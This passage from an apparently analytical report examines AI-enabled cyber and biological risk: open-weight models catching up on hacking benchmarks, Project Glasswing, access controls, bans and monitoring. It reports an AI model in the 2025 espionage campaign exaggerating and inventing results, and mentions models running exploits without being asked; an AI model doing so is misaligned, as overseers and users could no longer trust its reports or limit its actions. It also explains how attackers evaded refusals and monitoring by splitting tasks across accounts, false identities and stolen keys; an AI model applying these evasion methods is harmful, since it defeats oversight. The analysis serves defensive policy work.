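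An attempt on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. The V4-Pro figure is the price of a fixed amount of text, not of a successful attack, and V4-Pro got less far. A fairer comparison covers only the tasks that both models solved every time. On those, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro $0.28, about 45 times less. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 $6.12. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and AISI ran the open models through other companies, so an attacker's bill might differ.

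V4-Pro's safeguards occasionally made it refuse a task, mostly when the task involved reverse-engineering software, but these refusals didn't delay the testers for long.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights within two weeks. British and American government testers examined the model together before Moonshot published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* places it above GLM-5.2 but well below the best closed models.

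The ExploitBench test covers 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. Models get credit for each stage they reach on the way to a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. However, Kimi K3 never reached the last and most dangerous stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the victim's machine. The most capable closed models reached that stage on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

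On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times out of ten. With only ten attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

Kimi K3's single success still matters because the first model of any kind to take over this network, Claude Mythos Preview, did so only in April. The network has no defenders, no alarms and a deliberately planted way in, so the result applies to small, badly protected companies, not to a well-guarded bank. UK AISI and CAISI also found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, whereas they had to switch off some of the closed models' safeguards to test those models. Moonshot later published Kimi K3's weights, according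 to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

### Has an open model caught up with Mythos Preview?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. If open models trail by four to seven months, one should have matched it between early August and early November.

GLM-5.3 arrived near the start of that period. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August and held the weights back for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The weights therefore became available for anyone to download a little under five months after Mythos Preview appeared.

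Whether GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview depends on the task. At writing exploits, it came so close in Anthropic's tests on Chrome that chance could explain the difference. Lambert considers the threshold crossed. Results on a wider range of hacking work are less impressive. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 leads the open models on an index from the research group Epoch AI, and matches the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before August is January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. AsiaOne reported that GLM-5.3 also trailed the leading models in Irregular's tests.

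Z.ai said that its GLM-5.3 model beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). It did worse than Western models on other security tests. A comparison may also understate Fable 5's ability if its safeguards are on, because Anthropic's classifiers pass many hacking requests to a weaker model.

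So by the autumn an open model had roughly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits, but the evidence doesn't show that it could do the same in a long attack on a whole network. AISI had warned in July that it couldn't predict from its estimate whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. Z.ai repeated most of that jump within the usual lag, at least for exploits.

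The way Z.ai did this suggests that the next jump will be hard to predict. According to the model card for *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from further training after the main run. That training more than doubled its results on tests of exploitation, and its hacking ability grew faster than the company expected. If developers are surprised by their own models, forecasts won't give defenders much extra time. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so another team with enough skill and computing power could in principle have given them similar training. That is close to the sudden improvement in downloaded models that Toner feared.

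### A moving target and a falling price

While open models approached the level closed models had reached in April, the closed models also advanced. In November Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, which it says is better at finding flaws than its predecessor (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

OpenAI's models give the clearest measure of the current lead. On 1 December the UK institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). Both models, working unaided, compromised the institute's hardest simulated network in every run they completed. Unlike The Last Ones, this network was hardened, and its builders had left no deliberate way in. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The models had some advantages: their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup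 error gave them more initial access than the institute intended.

If the lag is again four to seven months, an open model as skilled as GPT-6 Astra, released in September, would appear between January and April 2027. This is an extrapolation from a handful of models, and a single company could make it wrong by publishing early or not publishing.

The median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on the network was $168. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If hacking followed the same trend, the $168 attack would cost about $13 after one year and $1 after two. This would matter little to a criminal attacking one company, since $168 is already cheap, but someone attacking thousands of companies could make 13 times as many attempts on the same budget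 after a year. Both would first need a capable model without safeguards, so for now access is a bigger obstacle than price.

### What defenders did with the time

Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, is the largest attempt so far to use this lead time. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 software flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

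Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 such projects.

| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source projects |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview reported a flaw of this severity | 6,202 |
| People had checked the report | 1,752 |
| They had confirmed the flaw and its severity | 1,094 |
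| Anthropic had told the maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers had repaired it | 75 |

About 91% of the model's reports that people checked described real flaws, though many were less severe than the model had estimated. But too few people were available to deal with the reports. Serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities to maintainers, who had confirmed repairs for 97, or about 6%.

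Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost no flaws had been repaired and that Anthropic asked the public to trust figures it wouldn't explain in detail. Timing partly explains the lack of repairs, because the count of repairs came 45 days after the project's launch and maintainers customarily get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. That custom also explains some of the secrecy, because describing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers.

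Schneier also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he were right, early access would have given defenders little that attackers didn't already have. Mozilla's tenfold increase suggests a real advantage, although the company may also have searched harder the second time.

Organisations that own their code can fix flaws faster. Customers of a security product built on Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, patched more than 2,100 flaws with the product in three weeks. Much defensive work can therefore be done without the most restricted models, as long as someone has the authority and time to change the code.

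The reporters Baptista and Chen describe Z.ai's argument that defensive tools should also reach small security teams and open-source developers. These groups had the longest repair backlogs. But publishing GLM-5.3 gave it to attackers at the same time, after vetted partners had used it for only two weeks. The average maintainer took about that long to repair one serious flaw, and Z.ai said its model had found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects.

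Security fixes can also help attackers. Corrected open-source code often becomes public before users receive the update, and anyone can compare it with the old version to find the flaw. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this interval, which they call the patch gap. Using about $1,000 of computing, the model produced attacks that worked on six recent releases of Firefox before Mozilla's fixes reached users, even though Mozilla repaired hundreds of flaws promptly. Early access lets defenders find more flaws, but each published fix opens another patch gap unless the update reaches users quickly.

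### The PHP emergency

Two of the critical flaws that became known in October 2026 were in PHP, which an estimated 70% of websites use. An attacker could use the flaws to run code on a website's server without logging in.

PHP's developers planned to announce the flaws and release the repairs together, but *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that details leaked one day early. The developers released the repairs on 21 October. Amazon had already recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, too early for the leak to explain it. Somebody had either found the flaws independently or heard about them earlier.

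Website operators still had to install the patch after its release. They spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the new version and how to tell whether it had installed correctly, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) reports that attacks rose sharply soon after the release and that many servers ran outdated versions of PHP. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among the organisations that temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026).

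As of 26 October, nobody had reported the feared wave of break-ins, though attackers had got into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*). Five days is too short to rule out break-ins that the victims hadn't noticed. Also on 26 October, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* a further serious flaw that would not get an emergency fix.

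It is encouraging that researchers with advanced AI models found these two flaws and that the developers released repairs. But the episode also shows that defenders may have little of their lead left by the time a repair is ready. Months of early access to a model can give them a long head start on finding a flaw, yet the first known attack on these two flaws came before the public had any defence.

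### Software and biology

A short adaptation buffer helps defenders much less in biology than in software, because defences against a virus are physical goods that have to be made and delivered. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, developed at record speed, took about eleven months from publication of the virus's genome to first authorisation in a Western country. Factories then had to make billions of doses.

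Toner, who isn't a biosecurity expert, sketches preparations much like those the OpenAI Foundation wants to fund. Some would take far longer than others. A government could tighten the screening of DNA orders fairly quickly because the technology exists, but broadly effective vaccines need years of research that may not succeed.

No comparable measurement exists of how far open models lag behind closed ones in biology, and AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other abilities. If the lag were also four to seven months, it would be shorter than the fastest vaccine development in history, so defenders would have to start work well before a closed model became dangerous. OpenAI wrote in early 2025 that its models were on the cusp of helping novices make known pathogens, and Toner thought the buffer for that ability had already begun by then.

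Defenders in biology have an advantage over those in software. Programmers have to keep making repairs because each new model may find flaws that earlier ones missed, but cleaner indoor air or a stockpile of good masks would help against many airborne diseases, including ones nobody has thought of making yet. Governments can therefore build these defences without knowing which virus a future model might help someone produce, and without waiting for a test to show that it can.

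## How well access controls and monitoring work

Access controls and monitoring help preserve closed models' lead only if they stop the people who would misuse those models. They have worked best for a few heavily restricted models. Organised groups using ordinary accounts have repeatedly regained access after bans, and monitoring has often detected them only after they had got much of what they wanted.

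There is less evidence on how well access controls and monitoring work than there is for safeguards. A tester who tries to jailbreak a model knows when the attempt has worked and can report how long it took. Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for how often people evade identity checks, or how long they can misuse an account before the company notices. Most of the evidence comes from AI companies' descriptions of people they caught, which can show that a control sometimes fails but not how often.

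### Accounts in other people's names

Anthropic can ask for proof of identity when an account looks suspicious, for instance because someone seems to be reselling Claude or using it from China, where the company doesn't offer it. It bans people who fail the check, but doesn't say how many pass by using someone else's identity.

Criminals can get past this kind of check at other businesses. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes a Russian-speaking group that automated sign-ups at exchanges and online marketplaces, including the identity checks, and stored the verified accounts for later use. The group also took over sessions that real people had verified.

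A thief can skip the check by stealing an API key, a code that lets a program use a customer's account. The customer has already passed any checks, so the thief's requests appear to come from a legitimate user. One French-speaking activist used stolen keys for a month-long hacking campaign against European political parties and related organisations. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used another stolen key for about three weeks. In every case Anthropic describes, the thieves took the keys from customers' systems, not Anthropic's. An AI company's control over access therefore depends partly on how well its customers protect their keys.

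### Outsiders with a restricted model

A few people in a private online forum got access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its restricted release, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Fortune (2026), also citing Bloomberg, reported that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group still had access two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

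The group could use the model but didn't have its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access. But the list of approved users had failed to keep the group out on the first day, and the group then used the model regularly for two weeks without being removed. Its members reportedly didn't use the model for hacking, so a classifier looking for dangerous requests might have found nothing. To catch them, Anthropic would have had to notice that unapproved people were using the account.

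Professional criminals have had less success, which suggests that a contractor's access was more useful than hacking skill. The Russian-speaking group that automated sign-ups also wanted a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't released. It attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen routes to the model, but Anthropic says every route failed.

Anthropic also says that only one of the misuse cases in its September report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model. This is encouraging, but the number would also be low if misuse of those models were harder to detect.

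### What happened after the bans

The best evidence on bans comes from companies that used false accounts to copy Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Distillation is a normal way to make a smaller version of one's own model, but Anthropic forbids rivals from distilling Claude.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 false accounts. The developers bought access from resellers that spread the traffic over many accounts, and when Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic caught one developer, MiniMax, while it was still collecting exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic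 to that model within 24 hours.

The September report gives figures for later campaigns.

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total given |
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million from May to July |

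DeepSeek and Moonshot were using Claude again, on a much larger scale, within months of Anthropic exposing them. Some of the increase may come from better detection, and some of the later traffic consisted of requests from the companies' own customers, which the companies had secretly passed to Claude. Even so, the bans hadn't kept either company out. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool.

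Anthropic has a commercial interest in making these accusations against its competitors. But OpenAI has made a similar complaint. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

Copying a model is a demanding test of bans because it takes money and a very large number of exchanges. The February campaigns averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which is a small part of what a developer needs but more than enough for the 100-question weapon project that Redwood Research imagined. But the weapon-maker's questions would look more suspicious, and the police might get involved.

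Smaller groups have also returned after bans. In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a virus more transmissible. The request came through a platform that served dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the platform's operator returned within days.

Classifiers sometimes block harmful use when access controls fail. Another researcher in an unsupported region spent weeks using Claude to plan work on a dangerous form of bird flu. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked such work, so the researcher had to use two of its weakest, which Anthropic judged gave mostly clerical help. According to Anthropic, Z.ai's staff tried to copy Fable 5's hacking skills before releasing GLM-5.3, gave up because of the safeguards, and turned to an older Claude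 model and another American company's best model, which they thought were less well protected.

Anthropic concludes from its five biology cases that the most advanced biological abilities can be offered safely only through programmes for trusted users. The cases show that a classifier often can't tell what a researcher intends. But all five involved people who had already got around Anthropic's regional restrictions, so a trusted-user programme would need much better checks than the ones they evaded.

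### Rebuilding a restricted tool from its paper

An access list also fails if people can make their own copy of what it protects. Biologists use specialised AI tools to design proteins and other molecules, and some developers keep the code and weights private because the tools could also help someone design a weapon. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the security nonprofit NTI, recommends basing access on how risky a tool is and what kind of access the user wants. But developers often still publish a paper on how the tool works, which could help others build a copy.

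In *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, October 2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio tested whether that is enough for a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs, to rebuild the tool. They gave four agents the training data and either the tool's paper or only its abstract. Each agent had 12 hours on one graphics chip, with no internet connection, and made three attempts under each condition.

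The researchers scored the rebuilt tools on one function each, as a percentage of the original's score.

| Tool | Is the original code public? | Average scores of the four agents with the full paper | Average cost of an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unnamed tool that designs drug-like molecules | No | 99% to 101% | $12.73 |
| ProteinMPNN, which finds sequences for a given protein shape | Yes | 77% to 110% | $19.22 |
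| RFdiffusion3, which generates new protein structures | Yes | No clear success | $31.24 |

The unnamed tool is the most relevant to managed access because its developer had withheld the code. All four agents also matched its score when they had only the abstract. For that function, keeping the code secret gave no protection against someone with suitable data and a few dollars. But the researchers measured only whether the molecules were chemically valid, which is a low standard because a valid molecule may do nothing useful or harmful.

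On ProteinMPNN, Claude Opus 5 averaged 110% with the paper and 101% with the abstract. This doesn't mean it built a better tool, since it was working towards a single score. It may also have remembered published code. An automated check found some sign of this in 17 of 24 attempts on ProteinMPNN and three of 24 on the unnamed tool.

GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to match RFdiffusion3, but it had made a lookup table of known structures instead of a tool that could generate new ones. Claude Opus 5's best attempt scored 60%, and its designs were much less varied than natural proteins. The time limit may explain some of this. When Muthupandiyan and colleagues ran RFdiffusion3's original training code for 12 hours on the same kind of chip, it scored zero.

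The test covers only three tools, and agents may be unable to rebuild complex ones for a while, though AISI expects them to get better at this (*Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?*, 2026). A rebuilt tool also adds much risk only if it offers something that public tools don't. GovAI judged that the genetic model a non-expert restored in a weekend posed a low risk, because other public models already outperformed it.

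The researchers supplied the training data, which is the most useful detail for developers. Having the full paper instead of the abstract raised the average score on ProteinMPNN by only about eight points, so writing vaguer papers would achieve little. Restricting dangerous data could achieve more, at least where that data isn't already public. Developers can also make coding agents refuse to help. Claude Fable 5 refused the researchers' tasks, but the open-weight model Kimi K3 attempted them.

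### The espionage campaign of 2025

Monitoring is supposed to catch people who get past the other controls. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group, which it linked to the Chinese state, using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

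Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work in the attacks. The operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, while software divided each attack into small tasks for several copies of Claude. The operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms, and each task looked like ordinary security testing, so refusal training didn't stop the attacks. The volume and persistence of the activity eventually exposed it.

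By then the group had broken into a handful of its targets. It had stolen data, including login details, from at least one technology company, and there was evidence that it had passed its access to other teams for longer operations. Banning the group from Claude would not have removed those teams from the victims' networks.

Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't calculate how long it took to detect. After detecting it, the company spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them, and notifying victims and authorities. It later improved its classifiers for detecting hacking and began developing ways to detect automated attacks earlier.

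Ten days is much longer than the attacks themselves take. In one example, Claude found and exploited a flaw in one to four hours. In another, it copied and sorted a database in two to six hours. Some of the criminals in the September 2026 report needed two or three hours to complete a break-in. Monitoring that takes a day to raise an alarm probably won't protect such a group's first victim, but it can limit how many others the group reaches.

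Monitoring partly succeeded against the campaign. Anthropic found an operation that its model had failed to recognise as harmful, and most of the targets apparently were not broken into. It is unclear how much the bans contributed to that, because some attacks would have failed anyway. Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work.

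### What threat reports leave out

AI companies now publish regular reports on the misuse they have stopped. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Its September report covers a much wider range of misuse, including fraud, surveillance, propaganda, and weapons development.

OpenAI has reported similar activity. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers a Russia-linked network that used ChatGPT to produce social media posts, and the *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an operation that invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer to criticise the United States. Anthropic says Google has published a tracker of attempts to copy models.

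Monitoring can sometimes catch influence campaigns early, because an AI company may see propagandists planning one before they publish anything. Anthropic shut down a French advertising agency's network of about 70 fake news sites before it had built a real audience. However, influence campaigns often fail to attract readers, so this one might have failed even without Anthropic's ban.

A count of banned accounts can't show how much misuse a company missed. If the number doubles, misuse may have doubled, or detection may have improved. Anthropic says it chose its September cases because they were notable and new, so they aren't a representative sample even of the misuse it found.

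AI companies began some investigations of misuse after tips from outsiders, which suggests that their own monitoring misses some misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian fraud network that the company began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from investigators who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation.

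Reports from outsiders could also help estimate how much harmful use monitoring misses. Suppose outsiders reported 20 harmful operations and the company had already found 12 of them. If those 20 were typical, the company would be catching about 60% of such operations. The true share could be lower, because the cases outsiders find may be unusually visible. The closest equivalent to a jailbreak test would be for a company to hire people to imitate attackers on ordinary accounts, then publish how many it caught and how quickly.

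### A hundred dangerous people among 100 million

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when the people it is meant to find are rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose a service has 100 million users, 100 of whom are dangerous, and its detector catches 99% of the dangerous users and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It would flag 99 dangerous users and about 100,000 harmless ones.

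The detector flags 99 dangerous people and about 100,000 harmless ones, so banning everyone it flags would punish about 1,000 harmless people for every dangerous one. If each review took half an hour, checking them all would take about 50,000 hours, or more than 25 years of full-time work for one reviewer.

A second check makes the list manageable. Suppose the second check and a third each keep 90% of the dangerous users on the list but only 1% of the others.

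| Stage | Harmless users still flagged | Dangerous users still flagged | Share of flagged users who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first check | About 100,000 | 99 | 0.1% |
| After the second check | About 1,000 | 89 | 8% |
| After the third check | About 10 | 80 | 89% |

After the second check, one reviewer could get through the list in about 14 weeks. But each check also misses some dangerous users. The first missed one, and the three together missed 20.

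The improvement also depends on the checks making different mistakes. A vaccine researcher's questions may look suspicious to both detectors. If the second also wrongly flagged half of the harmless users instead of 1%, about 50,000 would remain, and only about one in 560 flagged users would be dangerous. A check that uses different information, such as whether the user works at a real laboratory, would help more than another program reading the same conversation.

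The problem is much smaller for common crimes. If 100,000 of the 100 million users were running scams, the first detector alone would flag about 99,000 of them and a similar number of harmless users. A company could reasonably ask everyone it flagged for identification. Monitoring is therefore better suited to fraud and everyday hacking than to bioterrorism, where dangerous users are very rare and missing one could be catastrophic.

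### Misuse that one company can't see

Attackers can split a project across several accounts. In the earlier example of a weapon project, reviewers had about a 99.4% chance of catching someone who asked all 100 questions from one account. If the attacker instead asks ten questions from each of ten accounts, reviewers are just as likely to catch at least one account, but on average they catch only four. The other six get all their answers unless the company realises that the accounts are connected.

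Linking accounts controlled by the same attacker is as important as detecting dangerous questions. Anthropic connected DeepSeek's accounts partly through shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and it now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one by one. Tracing them is harder when a reseller mixes an attacker's requests with those of many unrelated customers.

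Misuse is even harder to detect when the work is spread over several companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that attackers may use different models at different stages. The virus researchers' platform, for example, sent a competitor's model requests that Claude would refuse. Each company then sees only part of the project, and the requests that Claude would refuse may be the most revealing part. Companies share warnings about such cases, but usually after one of them has noticed something suspicious.

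Some customers have agreements under which the AI company doesn't store their requests or the answers. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this, but it prevents investigators from going back to look for a pattern. The virus researchers' platform used such a service to hide what its users were asking, and those users could still reach Claude that way after the bans. Anthropic now considers some data retention necessary to offer its most capable models safely in biology.

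Privacy law also limits monitoring and the sharing of customer data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, restricts how long companies may keep personal data and requires a legal basis for sharing it. Companies can often justify keeping records for security, but not storing every conversation indefinitely in case it proves useful. The same rules make it harder for companies to share lists of banned customers.

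Nobody can monitor a downloaded model from outside. One Chinese military researcher used Claude to build software for targeting air defences while running a separate model on an internal network. Anthropic could ban the researcher from Claude but had no control over the other model. A ban also can't undo work a user has already finished. A group in Yemen that was developing guided weapons had already built simulation software that ran without Claude by the time Anthropic banned the group.

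### Do many requests give an attacker away?

Each task in the 2025 espionage campaign looked legitimate, but the activity as a whole did not. This supports the argument that each extra request is another chance to catch an attacker. An attacker who wants to stay hidden has to work more slowly or attack fewer targets, which is also a benefit.

But a large number of requests helps expose misuse only if something about them looks wrong. In April 2026, Anthropic found a Chinese company using Claude to play thousands of invented people on dating apps. Over two weeks, these personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 users, and Claude handled about 2.36 million messages. The company's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing service, and no single exchange revealed that the company was deceiving its customers for money.

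The company also has to act in time. Suppose, for illustration, that each request in a hacking campaign has a one in 1,000 chance of setting off an alarm. The first alarm would come after 1,000 requests on average. The 2025 group's software made several requests a second at its peak, and at three a second, 1,000 requests take less than six minutes. An automatic ban could then stop the attack almost at once. If a person didn't review the alarm until the next day, the attackers could finish several thefts before then. But automatic bans are hard to justify when most alarms are false. Blocking the account only until someone reviews it would harm innocent users less, though it could still interrupt a security team during an emergency.

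Reviewers have more time to catch biological projects because laboratory work is slow. If a company caught someone on the twentieth of 100 questions, that person would not get the other 80 answers. Still, a bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks before Anthropic discovered the work.

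## How much harm has followed when safeguards failed

There are far more known cases of testers breaking safeguards than of criminals causing serious harm by doing so, partly because many crimes involving AI don't require a jailbreak. Bengio and colleagues found good documentation of people using AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and nonconsensual sexual images, but little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are.

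### Crimes that outsiders investigated

Police, regulators and independent security researchers have no product to defend, though they usually see less of users' conversations with AI models than the AI companies that publish threat reports do.

Las Vegas police investigated the first case in the table, and the FBI investigated the second. Ukraine's computer emergency response team analysed LameHug, malicious software that it linked with moderate confidence to a Russian state hacking group. The Israeli firm Gambit Security reported the thefts in Mexico. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, began investigating the social network X over images its users made with Grok.

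| Case | Model | What happened to the safeguards | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion outside a Las Vegas hotel, January 2025 | ChatGPT (closed) | No known failure; OpenAI said the answers contained public information and warnings | The attacker died and seven people had minor injuries |
| Bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, May 2025 | A chat program that the FBI didn't name | Unknown | The bomber died and four people were injured |
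| LameHug, July 2025 | A Qwen model (open-weight), run by an online service | Apparently never triggered | Attempted theft of documents from Ukrainian officials; extent not public |
| Thefts from Mexican government agencies, from December 2025 | Claude (closed) | The hacker overcame its initial objections | About 150 gigabytes of data, according to Gambit |
| Sexual images on X, around January 2026 | Grok (closed) | The model met many of the requests without a jailbreak | Sexual images of real people, including children |

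Only the Mexican case clearly involved someone getting past a model's refusals. Some of the organizations Gambit named said they had found no breach, so the scale of the theft is disputed. If Gambit is right, breaking a model's safeguards helped one person steal a great deal of sensitive data.

Better resistance to jailbreaks would probably have made little difference in the other cases. Books and websites also explain explosives. LameHug used its model to generate ordinary commands for listing a computer's details and copying documents, which an office administrator might also want. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a model often lacks the context to recognise harm. Grok's problem was simpler, because its developer could have blocked such images from the start.

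Five well-known cases don't show how often each kind of failure occurs, especially with open-weight models. A company that runs a closed model has records that can connect the model to a crime, whereas someone who runs a downloaded model leaves records only on their own computer. Investigators could identify the model LameHug used because the software contacted an online service to use it. A small number of known crimes is therefore weaker evidence of safety for open-weight models than for closed ones.

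### Writing a plan and carrying it out

Uplift is how much a model adds to what a person could already do with other tools. To measure it, researchers give one group of novices access to AI and another only the internet, then compare their results. If the uplift is small, even a complete jailbreak gives a novice little extra help.

The UK AI Security Institute asked people without a scientific background to write step-by-step laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

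Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so multiplying the odds by 4.7 doesn't multiply the number of people who succeed by 4.7. If, hypothetically, 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, their odds would have been one to four. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives a success rate of about 54% with AI. A hypothetical starting rate of 5% would rise to about 20%. Either would be a large improvement, but only in people's ability to write instructions.

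*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly large effect in work done on a computer. Across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts with the internet but not AI had also done four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices could have got more help from them than they did.

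AI had a much smaller effect on laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, were randomly assigned to use AI (77 people) or only the internet (76). Over eight weeks in summer 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training but no scientific instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

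The main measure was how many people completed three tasks that model producing a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The trial used a type of virus common in gene therapy. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers switched off. The trial therefore comes close to directly testing how much a complete failure of those classifiers would have helped a novice in mid-2025.

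| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure, but the difference could easily be due to chance. There were so few successes that AI could have cut the completion rate by three quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That is most consistent with a modest benefit, but also consistent with none.

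This estimate can't be compared directly with the institute's 4.7, because an improvement always looks larger when measured in odds, especially when success is common. When the task was growing cells, for example, about 1.25 times as many people succeeded with AI, but the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high. Even allowing for this, AI helped much more with writing instructions than with following them in the lab.

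The models' mistakes were part of the reason. They often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Their instructions for growing cells were usable, and the AI group succeeded at that about six days sooner on average. Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, which makes sense for skills that are easier to watch than to read about.

A newer model might make fewer of those mistakes. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, so more people might have finished if they'd had a few more weeks or better advice. But the trial gave everyone a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find or build, and nobody had to make a dangerous virus or spread it. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn many novices into competent virologists, but it doesn't show what the models of late 2026 would do.

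It also provides little evidence about hacking, where the gap between plan and action is much narrower. Code that exploits a flaw is already the tool an attacker needs, and a model connected to the internet can run it, as several have done without being asked.

### The Medicare breach

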